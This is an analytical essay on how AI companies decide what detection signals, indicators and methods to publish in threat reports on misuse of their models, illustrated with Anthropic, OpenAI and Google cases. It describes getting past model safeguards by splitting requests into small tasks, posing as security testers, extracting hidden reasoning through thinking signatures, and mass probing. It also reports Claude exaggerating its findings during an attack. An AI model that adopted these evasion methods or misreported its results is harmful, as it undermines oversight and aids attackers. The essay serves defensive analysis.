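# Publishing or withholding detection signals in AI companies' threat reports

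## What do AI companies' threat reports contain, and what is a detection signal?

Companies that sell access to large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, look for customers who use the models for fraud, hacking, propaganda or spying. They close the accounts they catch and occasionally publish case studies of the misuse in threat reports. They have to decide how much to reveal about how they found the accounts, because the same detail can help other defenders and warn future attackers.

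Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. After banning the accounts, Anthropic published the web domains behind the apps and sent the studio's app-store identities directly to Apple and Google. It did not publish the pattern it had used to identify the accounts, writing only that "broader account abuse detection" often catches accounts of this kind.

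A bank or an email provider can block a domain. The pattern in the accounts would interest other AI companies, but also other studios trying to avoid a ban.

### A short history

OpenAI says its series of threat reports began in February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia and described each in about a sentence. It left the technical details to a post published the same day by Microsoft, its partner in the investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered campaigns that try to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them. Later issues include OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

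Anthropic followed a year after OpenAI with *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which has "March 2025" in its title but came out on 23 April. Anthropic published more reports in August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google's Threat Intelligence Group also publishes threat reports, including a 2026 tracker on illicit distillation, the covert, large-scale collection of one model's answers to train another without permission.

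A transparency report is a regular publication on how a company enforces its rules, and it may contain totals, case studies or both. It differs from a threat report, though the two can overlap.

### Five things a company can reveal

The least technical part of a threat report describes who the actors were, what they attempted and how far they got. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI described accounts that invented US-based and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

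A company can also publish indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are traces of an attack that others can search for, such as a domain name, an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or a file's hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). In influence operations, the traces are often websites and social media accounts. Anthropic published a sample from a network of about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X. Security engineers sometimes use the term more broadly. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, also counts an attacker's methods as indicators when they are distinctive enough.

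Those methods are called the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). For example, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware. If so, the agents rewrote the malware until no product flagged it. Readers can learn from that account without being given any files or addresses.

Threat reports also refer to the company's own detection signals, which are features of accounts, payments, traffic or prompts that it uses to find misuse on its service. A signal usually has a threshold, the score or count at which the system flags, blocks or bans. The score often comes from a classifier, a trained model that rates text or behaviour for signs of a given kind of misuse. To give an invented example, a full disclosure might read "we review any 20 accounts that pay with cards from one issuer and send the same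 opening prompt within a day". The published wording is much vaguer. Anthropic writes of "behavioral signatures" and "signals of irregular activity", and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a focus on patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges with the model, which is too little detail for a reader to rebuild either company's rules.

Finally, a company can publish totals and error rates. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in the distillation campaign that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, but it does not publish a systematic error rate with its totals. A total alone can mislead readers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of the abusive ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban 900 abusers and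 9,990 honest customers. It could truthfully report 10,890 bans, even though about 92% of them were errors.

### Leftover traces and live signals

Much of the argument about publication goes wrong because people treat indicators and detection signals as the same thing. Once Anthropic has banned the dating-app studio, indicators such as the studio's domains are of little further use to Anthropic, but they may have just become useful to everyone else. Paine and colleagues point out that defenders can check old records, such as logged domain lookups, for a newly published indicator and discover a break-in that happened months ago. This works even if the attacker stopped using the domain on the day of publication.

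A detection signal remains useful after a ban, including against people who had no part in the original case. Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba reached through residential proxies (relays that make traffic seem to come from home connections), using disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to another, where some accounts carried requests from two more Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a company can recognise such a pool by a shared feature, it can use that feature to find several organisations, but publishing the feature would inform all of them.

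An item in a threat report is a detection signal if the company still relies on it to find people it has not yet caught. Such an item can also be useful to outsiders. They can block a proxy's address, for example, which the company may also be using to find the proxy's other customers. Anthropic linked one reseller of Claude access to an account farm it had already banned because the two shared proxies. A description of TTPs can also reveal a signal. Anthropic reports that the operator of the 70 news sites demanded the same output format, exact character limits and three to four internal links in every article, and a careful operator who read this might vary those details. Some accounts of how a company found a case reveal no signal, such as Anthropic's statement that it began its inquiry into a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

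Signal decay is the loss of a signal's power to detect abuse over time, whether from publication or another cause. Paine and colleagues list several ways an indicator can stop being useful: the attacker changes methods, a defender fixes the weakness, or an outside service that the attacker used goes offline. A signal can decay because a smaller share of abusive accounts have the feature or because a larger share of honest accounts do. The share of honest accounts can rise even if attackers change nothing. For example, as more people go online through VPNs and cloud services, more of them share each IP address, so a matching address is weaker evidence of abuse.

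### The Pyramid of Pain

Security teams commonly rank indicators using *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013), which orders them by how hard they are for an attacker to change once defenders start blocking them. Bianco devised the ranking in response to a threat report on a Chinese hacking group that the security firm Mandiant had just published. The report had long technical appendices, and Bianco noticed that readers focused on the list of domains and mostly ignored the data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved, which he thought was more valuable.

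Paine and colleagues set out six levels, from the bottom up:

- Hash values. A hash identifies one exact file. The attacker escapes by changing anything in the file, however trivial.
- IP addresses. The attacker may need a new hosting provider, or new code if the address is written into the malware.
- Domain names. Registration is cheap, but a name that imitates a particular organisation takes some choosing.
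- Network and host artefacts. These are marks that an attack leaves in traffic or on a machine, such as the rhythm at which malware contacts its server. Some are outside the attacker's direct control.
- Tools. The attacker has to find or write other software and learn to use it.
- TTPs. The attacker has to plan the attack differently.

The number of known indicators roughly follows the same shape. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open exchange for threat data, held about 5.5 million file hashes, 27,000 malware families and 631 groups defined by their methods. Domain names were an exception, at nearly 65 million, perhaps because some malware generates them automatically.

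Longer-lasting indicators are less precise. A good hash matches one file and practically never another, so it causes almost no false alarms, but an attacker can make it worthless in a moment. Indicators at higher levels last longer but also match more innocent activity. Paine and colleagues give the example of the text string with which a program identifies itself to a website, since an attacker's tool may send the same string as ordinary software. Two imprecise indicators seen together can still be strong evidence, which is one reason to collect indicators at every level. Fragile indicators are also useful because some attackers never bother to evade them.

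The pyramid is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and Paine and colleagues themselves write that the exact trade-offs between pain, fragility and precision still need research. It has nonetheless shaped how defenders build detections. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a method for making detections both robust and accurate, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense first released in 2023. AI may be making it easier for attackers to recover when defenders block indicators in the middle of the pyramid, such as artefacts. Bianco valued artefacts because blocking them forced attackers to rework their tools by hand, but the Russian group in Anthropic's report had given that work to software agents.

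### Where an AI company's signals would sit

Bianco was thinking of intruders in other people's networks, whereas an AI company watches accounts on its own service, so this report makes the placement below by analogy.

| Signal | Nearest level | What the attacker must do to change it | Who else would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact email address | Hash value | Register another, often by script | Practically nobody |
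| Payment card number | Domain name | Get another virtual or stolen card | The rightful owner, if the card is stolen |
| Proxy network | IP address for a single exit; network artefact for the whole network | Switch exits, or find a new supplier | Customers who use the same network for privacy |
| Prompt pattern | Network or host artefact | Reword the template | Developers with similar templates |
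| Workflow | TTPs | Reorganise the operation | Businesses that run similar jobs in bulk |

Some signals are hard to assign to a single row. A single disposable address belongs at the bottom, but the habit of signing up with random addresses shortly before use belongs higher, and many people who value their privacy do the same. Prompt patterns are even harder to place. Thomas Roccia, in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, argues that prompts are becoming the new indicators of compromise. His open-source tool NOVA can match a prompt by keywords, by meaning, or by asking a language model to judge it. An attacker can evade a keyword match by using a synonym, but may have to ask for something else to evade a match on meaning.

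At the top level, it is hard to detect misuse without also flagging legitimate use. Anthropic found it hard to identify one Russian buyer of military and civilian goods because each request, such as one for a price quote or a tender document, looked ordinary on its own.

The original pyramid also leaves out resellers, who supply accounts, cards and proxies in bulk. An attacker can buy a fresh set of everything in the first three rows, so those signals belong lower in the pyramid than the analogy with domains and addresses suggests.

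### Two ways to see the choice

The argument for publishing a pattern that reliably exposes fraudulent accounts starts from how little of an operator's activity one company sees. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and some operators use several AI models at different stages of their work. An operator banned from one platform can continue on another, where the staff may not know what to look for. The operator knows its own methods and that something about them failed, but other defenders don't, so on this view withholding the pattern hurts them most. Roccia found neither indicators nor prompts in Anthropic's first report, so he had to guess at likely prompts before he could write any detection rules.

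Publication also affects whether outsiders can trust a company's findings. AI companies ban customers and accuse governments, and sometimes competitors, based on evidence that only they have. Outsiders who cannot see how a company reached its finding must take its word for it. The chance to learn from these reports also may not last. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, calls such reports a "brief window" because he expects attackers to move to models on their own machines, where no company can watch them.

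The argument for withholding a detection signal is that a banned operator knows it was caught but not which of its behaviors gave it away. Attackers will work hard to find out. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. This is probing, repeated attempts to learn from a system's responses what it detects. Publishing the signal spares attackers that work, including those the company has yet to find. The company can't take the information back, and it may not notice the damage, because alarms drop both when abuse stops and when attackers learn to disguise it as ordinary use.

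## What do AI companies publish now, and what do they hold back?

AI companies publish a good deal about the people they ban but much less about how they found them. How much they reveal also depends on the type of misuse. The clearest example is Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026, which covers seven types: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biology, scams and distillation. Anthropic usually lists indicators of compromise for the hacking cases but lists none for the weapons cases.

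### Hacking

Anthropic profiles six hacking groups and publishes indicators for five of them. Depending on the group, these include IP addresses the attackers worked from, domains they controlled, Telegram groups they used and places where they put stolen data. For the Russian espionage group, Anthropic also names the malware, which runs on Windows, Android and iPhones.

The exception is a group of Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha who used Claude to find flaws in other companies' security products. Anthropic reports that two of them were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and that one was interviewing for a hacking job at the security company QiAnXin. Yet it does not name the security product in which they found several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic gives no reason, but naming the product would have shown other attackers where to look. It also refers to victims as "an airline"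 or "an energy company" instead of naming them.

The hacking cases include very little about how the accounts were found. Anthropic writes that it "detected and banned" accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, but not what first drew attention to them. Readers can use the indicators, but they can't tell whether Anthropic found the accounts through its own monitoring, a victim's complaint or a tip, which would help them judge how well the monitoring works.

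### Influence operations, surveillance and weapons

Anthropic promises to explain how it found each of the nine influence operations it reports. Outside tips led it to two of them, one in the Central African Republic and one in Kenya. The Kenya tip came from OpenAI, which warned Anthropic of repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. For the other seven, Anthropic usually cites only "internal detections" or "internal investigations".

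Only one of those seven comes with a specific clue. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination among the 70 invented news sites when they published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Revealing this gave away little, since anyone reading the sites could have noticed it. Anthropic also published an identifier from the sites' shared hosting that ties them to a single account, and offered the full list of domains separately.

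Some of the published details look more like detection signals. An operator in Bangladesh used a script that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and the operator in Kenya asked for exactly 50 tweets. Anthropic published these numbers and wrote that it had built detections around each operation's behaviour. If the batch sizes are part of those detections, the operators could avoid a match by asking for 14 headlines or 49 tweets. Anthropic may have judged that its detections would still work after such a change, or that the operators wouldn't bother to make it, but it does not discuss the risk.

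The surveillance cases include features that are harder for operators to drop. For a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, the indicators include the unit's document templates and the official vocabulary in its prompts. The operator presumably could not change either unless the superiors who read the files agreed. Elsewhere, Anthropic mentions that two Chinese operations shared a commercial VPN exit but does not give the address. It also says it is tracking the actors' "digital signatures" but does not describe them.

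Anthropic also admits where its safeguards failed, a kind of disclosure outside the five categories. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards did worse when the developer split the work into small tasks across several sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets used the same tactic and got some of its requests through. Outsiders need such admissions to judge the safeguards, but attackers can also learn from them which approach has worked.

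Anthropic traces four of its six weapons cases to "internal investigations into suspected weapons development". It publishes no indicators for any of the six, though it shared information about some of them with governments and other companies. Anthropic does not say why it publishes none. Guidance software for a rocket leaves little that a bank or a hospital could block, and that may be reason enough not to publish indicators.

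### The dating apps

Anthropic comes closest to a general rule for indicators in the case of the dating-app studio, which it calls GTG-15001. It limits the published list to infrastructure it believes the operator controls and that is "useful to the community". Both conditions make sense, because blocking an address the operator shares with others may cut off innocent people, and an indicator nobody can act on wastes defenders' time. The list contains four web addresses, an IP address, the address of the studio's server on Google Cloud, the identifiers of two mobile apps and ten brand names.

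The IP address belongs to a US proxy that the studio used to send its requests to Claude. Anthropic had therefore seen the address on its own service and could also have used it there as a detection signal. It published the address and the month it saw it, April 2026. By September, the address may no longer have been much use for catching the studio.

Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and the details of how the apps got through store review. It also describes the main tricks publicly. Part of each app's interface appeared only during a review, and the studio could hide the browser that sent payments to outside processors. The studio also varied the names inside the code of more than 20 versions so that the stores' similarity checks would not link them. Any app store can learn from this account, but only Apple and Google received the publishers' identities. Anthropic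 does not say why it divided the material this way, but Apple and Google can remove the apps from their stores, and a public list might have prompted the studio to open new publisher accounts before the apps were removed.

According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation. Readers can infer that the studio's accounts exposed it more than its conversations did, but not which features of the accounts did so.

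### Biology

In the biology section, Anthropic says it is leaving out the research institutions, the countries and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved". The people in these cases are working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and it says that identifying them or their labs could endanger them.

This explains the missing institutions and countries better than the missing agents and techniques, for which Anthropic gives no separate reason. Technical detail could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and in a small field it could also identify a lab. Anthropic does name chikungunya in one case, highly pathogenic avian influenza in another, and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in a third. It leaves out finer details, such as which mutations the researchers planned to introduce.

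Anthropic is much more open here about how it caught people. The report's fullest account of how a case was discovered begins in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help chikungunya spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that a military institute was to carry out the work, and the combination led them to investigate further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

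Anthropic describes several features of the accounts in the other biology cases. For example, the researcher working on avian influenza connected through a rented server in the United States and used a privacy-focused email provider with an automatically generated username. Someone planning similar work would learn from this what to avoid. But Anthropic gives no threshold, and many honest customers would match the same description.

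Anthropic also reveals what its classifier lets through. Two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins met few obstacles, because Anthropic built the classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic uses these cases to argue that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. It therefore had a policy reason to publish this classifier's limits that it did not have for the limits of its fraud detection, for example.

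### Distillation

Anthropic's disclosures in the distillation cases are almost the reverse of those in the biology cases. It names the organisations it accuses but says little about how it detected them. It names seven Chinese companies and gives the volume of traffic for five: 151 million exchanges for Alibaba, over 23 million for Moonshot between May and July 2026, 12.1 million for DeepSeek over 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu over 17 days and 400,000 for Xiaomi over 20 days. The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax.

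Anthropic describes its detection methods in only a few sentences. It uses metadata and unspecified irregularities to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, then tries to trace the activity to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time. It also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's capabilities. It publishes no addresses or domains, and it does not name the shell company that it says MiniMax uses to resell access to Claude. It expresses high confidence in its attributions but shows little of the evidence that connects the traffic to each company. Outsiders have more reason than usual to want to check that evidence, because these companies are Anthropic's competitors.

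Anthropic gives far more detail about the attackers' methods. When Claude answers a request, it returns a "thinking signature" in place of its raw reasoning. The signature is a reference that Anthropic's systems can use to look up the reasoning later. Moonshot saved the signature, started a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Anthropic described this method while still "introducing new methods" to defend against it, so others may have had a chance to copy the attack. Anthropic says it included only a small sample of the techniques it had seen, but doesn't explain how it chose them.

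### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's case studies describe operations at length but leave others to publish many of the technical traces. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI describes a group of Korean-language accounts that it banned for developing malware. Each account kept to one kind of task, and many were active during the same narrow periods. Only OpenAI could see this pattern, and it could use it to look for other groups. OpenAI wrote that it had shared "relevant indicators" with partners, but it did not include them in the case study.

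In the same report, OpenAI points readers to research by security companies. For instance, its case on Chinese-language phishing overlaps with published work by Proofpoint and Volexity. OpenAI mentions that at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, but it does not give the address.

OpenAI tends to give more detail about how it worked out who was behind an operation than about how it found the operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, its February 2026 report, names a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, Nimbus Hub Consulting, and explains why the people behind it were probably in mainland China. They wrote their prompts in simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. Readers can weigh this evidence, but the operators can read it too, and could switch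 to traditional characters next time.

The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), follows the same approach. OpenAI prints hashtags and screenshots, and explains that it linked certain accounts on X because they had few or no followers, dated from late 2025 and quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other. It also discloses a weaker connection to an earlier operation, which it calls "insufficient to conclusively establish" a link. OpenAI does not explain how it first found the ChatGPT accounts, print a list of indicators or give reasons for leaving anything out.

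OpenAI's later reports give at least some information about how its cases began. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, says the case began with an investigation of AI-generated social media posts, which led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI named the Russians' fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. According to OpenAI, the centre's employees in Latin America appeared not to know whom they were working for. Anthropic withheld the names of labs partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, whereas OpenAI named an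 organisation whose staff had apparently acted in good faith. The difference is defensible because the organisation was itself fake, and OpenAI could hardly warn people about it without naming it.

Google, by contrast, can see some attacks from the victim's side as well as the attacker's, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out in February, May, September and November. The May edition lists three sources for its findings: Google's AI model Gemini, the group's own research and Mandiant's work. The September edition also covers the misuse of AI tools that Google does not make. If Google publishes a domain that Mandiant found in a victim's network, it reveals nothing about how it monitors Gemini. Anthropic has less material of this kind. It writes that it loses sight of an influence operation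 once the operation goes live and has to rely on public research and data from other companies.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published data that is broader than a case study but more detailed than a total. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and published the results in aggregate, with the actors anonymised.

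The most common use of Claude was to develop attack tools, which 69% of the accounts did. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

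These percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The high scores for lateral movement may also partly reflect the scoring method, which they say gives that activity one of the highest weights.

The study helps defenders decide what to prepare for, but it gives them nothing to block and reveals little about Anthropic's detection. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers and probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) to catch techniques associated with high scores, but they don't list the signals. A reader might guess that lateral movement is one of them, but this would not help an attacker much because it is hard to take over a network without it. By contrast, the operator in Kenya could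 easily ask for 49 tweets.

Aggregate figures can also leave out what made a case serious. GTG-1002 was an espionage campaign whose published evidence outsiders have disputed. It had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with a medium score. According to the researchers, it stood out because its operators had Claude carry out long sequences of techniques largely on its own.

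### Counts of bans and appeals

The many numbers in threat reports are hard to compare or add up. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks since it began the series. Anthropic counts 29 accounts for the operator in Bangladesh, 16 for two Iranian surveillance units and 5,380 for the proxy network that Moonshot used. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, and it says they are not typical of misuse in general. The 832 accounts were also only some of those it banned for hacking. Readers can't work out from these figures how many customers either company bans.

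Counts of bans, appeals and successful appeals across a whole service belong in a transparency report, and Anthropic's September report has none. In one of its weapons cases, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing a swarm of attack drones, but eight did only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic's practice in its weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to the actor. It may have been right about all nine, but without appeal figures, readers can't tell how often such links turn out to be wrong.

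The biology section includes context that is rarely published. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The figure gives readers some idea of how unusual the published cases are, though it doesn't include an error rate.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Anthropic says it limits what it publishes to protect the scientists in the biology cases, to keep the dating-app indicators useful and to prevent readers from identifying the actors in the study of 832 accounts. None of these reasons is about keeping its detection methods secret. The closest it comes to giving that reason is a general remark in the September report that skilled attackers "continuously test our safeguards".

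It is still reasonable to infer that Anthropic withholds some signals so that attackers can't adapt to them. It publishes details specific to a single banned operator, such as the batch sizes in a script, but is vague about how it finds proxy networks with many customers. The biology cases fit this explanation less well, because Anthropic revealed several features of those accounts. It could also be withholding details to protect customers' privacy, keep promises to partners who supplied evidence, or avoid the legal risk of accusing a company. Without a stated policy, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is protecting a missing signal or simply left it out.

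| Kind of disclosure | Anthropic, September 2026 | Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and events | Detailed, but institutions and countries withheld in biology | Actors anonymised | Detailed |
| Indicators | Most hacking and influence cases, some surveillance cases and the dating apps; none for weapons, biology or distillation | None | Fake brands, front companies and hashtags; some technical indicators to partners only |
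| Attackers' methods | Detailed, including some that beat the safeguards | Counts for 482 techniques | Detailed |
| Detection signals and discovery | Brief in most cases, fullest in biology | General description only | Little on discovery, more on attribution |
| Totals and error rates | Counts for individual cases, no error rate | 832 accounts, a subset of those banned | More than 40 networks by October 2025 |
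| Stated reasons for withholding | Biology and the dating apps | Anonymity of the actors | None in the June report |

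## What do defenders and the public gain from published indicators?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contained no indicators. Ten months later, in its September 2026 report, Anthropic listed them for most of its hacking cases. Security researchers complained that they could neither act on the 2025 report nor check it, and the argument that followed showed that people want indicators for several different reasons.

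### The GTG-1002 report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

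A person chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude mapped their networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

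Anthropic published no domains, IP addresses or file hashes. It wrote that the group relied on open-source network scanners and password crackers but did not name the tools. It also left out the victims' names, the prompts and the code. It said it had notified the authorities, industry partners and, where appropriate, affected organisations.

### What the critics wanted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him calling the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) includes his harsher suggestion that Anthropic left out indicators to avoid being called out. If existing products already detect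 the group's tools, defenders lose little by not having the hashes, but they still can't check Anthropic's account.

Other critics explained how they would have used the missing details. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) pointed out that organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. He contrasted the report with an advisory on Chinese espionage by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security specialist called djnn, who expected a threat report to include domains, hashes, the attackers' tools and some recommendations.

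The researcher who writes as mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had given defenders no hard data but capable hackers a "blueprint". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and more about what had failed. Anthropic could not easily have satisfied both, since working prompts and code would have been much more useful to hackers. mbgsec also thought anyone able to build a useful program with Claude Code could have built the attackers' system, which suggests Anthropic's general description revealed little.

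### How well the replies hold up

Participants in a Hacker News discussion objected that indicators for a state-backed group go out of date too quickly to be useful, according to a summary titled *Anthropic's paper smells like bullshit*. The objection is reasonable if the indicators are used for blocking, because Anthropic published on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign, which gave the group plenty of time to change servers.

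The objection that attackers abandon their addresses is weaker when defenders use published indicators to find old break-ins. Anthropic reported that Claude had created a hidden account for later access in one victim's systems, and that the group appeared to have passed continuing access to other teams. A victim unknown to Anthropic could therefore still have had intruders in November. Given the addresses the group used in September, that victim could have searched its records for them, even if the group had since abandoned them.

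State-backed groups do not always change all their indicators, either. Paine and colleagues describe how Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and industry partners shared 21 indicators for APT33, a group that security companies consider state-sponsored. The list had nine hashes and email subject lines, five IP addresses and seven domains. Paine and colleagues call the list an effective tool for defenders, though they don't count the attacks it stopped, and they consider APT33's methods fairly unsophisticated for a state-backed group.

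A second reply is that an AI company sees prompts, not victims' networks. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. This limits what it can publish, but prompts can contain indicators. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes STORM-0817, an Iranian group that asked ChatGPT for help with Android malware and the server that would control it. OpenAI found the server's test domain in the group's work with ChatGPT and published it, along with six file paths on the server and the names of two malware packages. The malware was still in development, so OpenAI may have had these details before any victim did.

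Anthropic had indicators for GTG-1002 as well. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. He said they were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". The best answer to the charge that Anthropic left defenders with nothing is that the organisations it notified could investigate and its partners could search their own systems. But neither helps an organisation that has no such agreement and that Anthropic failed to identify as a target.

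Private sharing also does little to help the public check Anthropic's account. Recipients may be able to test some of the claims, but unless they speak publicly, everyone else has to take Anthropic's word for it. That criticism remains valid, but it doesn't justify some critics' further claim that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the campaign, because companies can have good reasons to leave out evidence.

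Indicators would not have settled the most heated argument, over how much Claude did on its own. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler doubts that attackers could get so much more out of the models than honest users do. An address or a hash could help confirm that an attack took place, but it would not show whether a person or Claude directed it. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain how it counted "tactical work". Klein later said that people had built the software framework that ran the attacks, and that building it was the hardest part.

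Anthropic also cited request rates of several operations per second as proof that the AI was working autonomously. The Hacker News commenter wging objected that an ordinary script can work that fast. Another commenter, gpi, pointed out that Anthropic had corrected its web summary on 14 November to say that the attackers had made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", not thousands per second. Outsiders would need timestamped logs, or at least a sample of prompts and results, to test the estimate properly.

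### What each benefit requires

People can benefit from a threat report in at least six ways, and only some of them depend on exact indicators.

| Benefit | What the company must supply | Is private sharing enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking live attacks | Exact, recent indicators | For recipients and the customers they protect |
| Finding past intrusions | Exact indicators, preferably with dates | For recipients |
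| Saving other defenders' work | Indicators with context, or a clear account of methods | For recipients |
| Linking cases across companies | Exact traces, or a distinctive description | Yes, if the right companies receive it |
| Testing the company's claims | Something outsiders can examine for themselves | Only if recipients report what they find |
| Informing policy | A credible account, ideally one that others have checked | For officials, but not for public debate |

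### Blocking, searching and saving work

A defender can block an attack by adding an indicator to a firewall or to the service that looks up domain names for an organisation's computers. Paine and colleagues note that a single entry can protect thousands of users. If a provider that filters domain lookups adds it, the provider's customers are protected even if they never see the report. This is especially useful to small organisations. Paine and colleagues imagine a small manufacturer that makes a critical component for a much larger company. It would be an attractive target and could not afford a team of investigators, but it could still use a list of malicious domains.

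A blocklist has to be exact and up to date. Cobalt Strike, for example, is a commercial tool for testing defences that attackers also use. Defenders can recognise its control servers by how they answer certain requests, then download the servers' settings and extract the addresses and domains they use. Attackers can change these easily, so defenders have to refresh the list regularly. Paine and colleagues report, from their experience of protecting public-sector organisations, that such lists disrupt attacks. The hashes of GTG-1002's open-source scanners would probably have made a poor blocklist, because legitimate security testers may use the same files. Its server addresses would have been more useful, at least for a while.

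Searching old records for a past intrusion also requires exact indicators, but they don't have to be recent. The defender must have kept the relevant logs, and the attacker must not have altered them. It helps to know when each indicator was in use, because an address that GTG-1002 rented in September might have belonged to an innocent customer by November. Even a perfect description of the group's methods is a poor substitute for indicators, since an old log of domain lookups may contain nothing to compare it with.

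Sharing also saves work. An investigator may need a long time to find one indicator, but others can copy it in seconds, and standard formats let security products load whole lists automatically. To weed out false alarms, defenders still need context, such as which group used an address, what it was for and when someone last saw it. They can then decide whether to block the address or just watch it. Paine and colleagues warn that preparing this context can take intensive analysis, so a company that publishes a bare list leaves much of that work to its readers.

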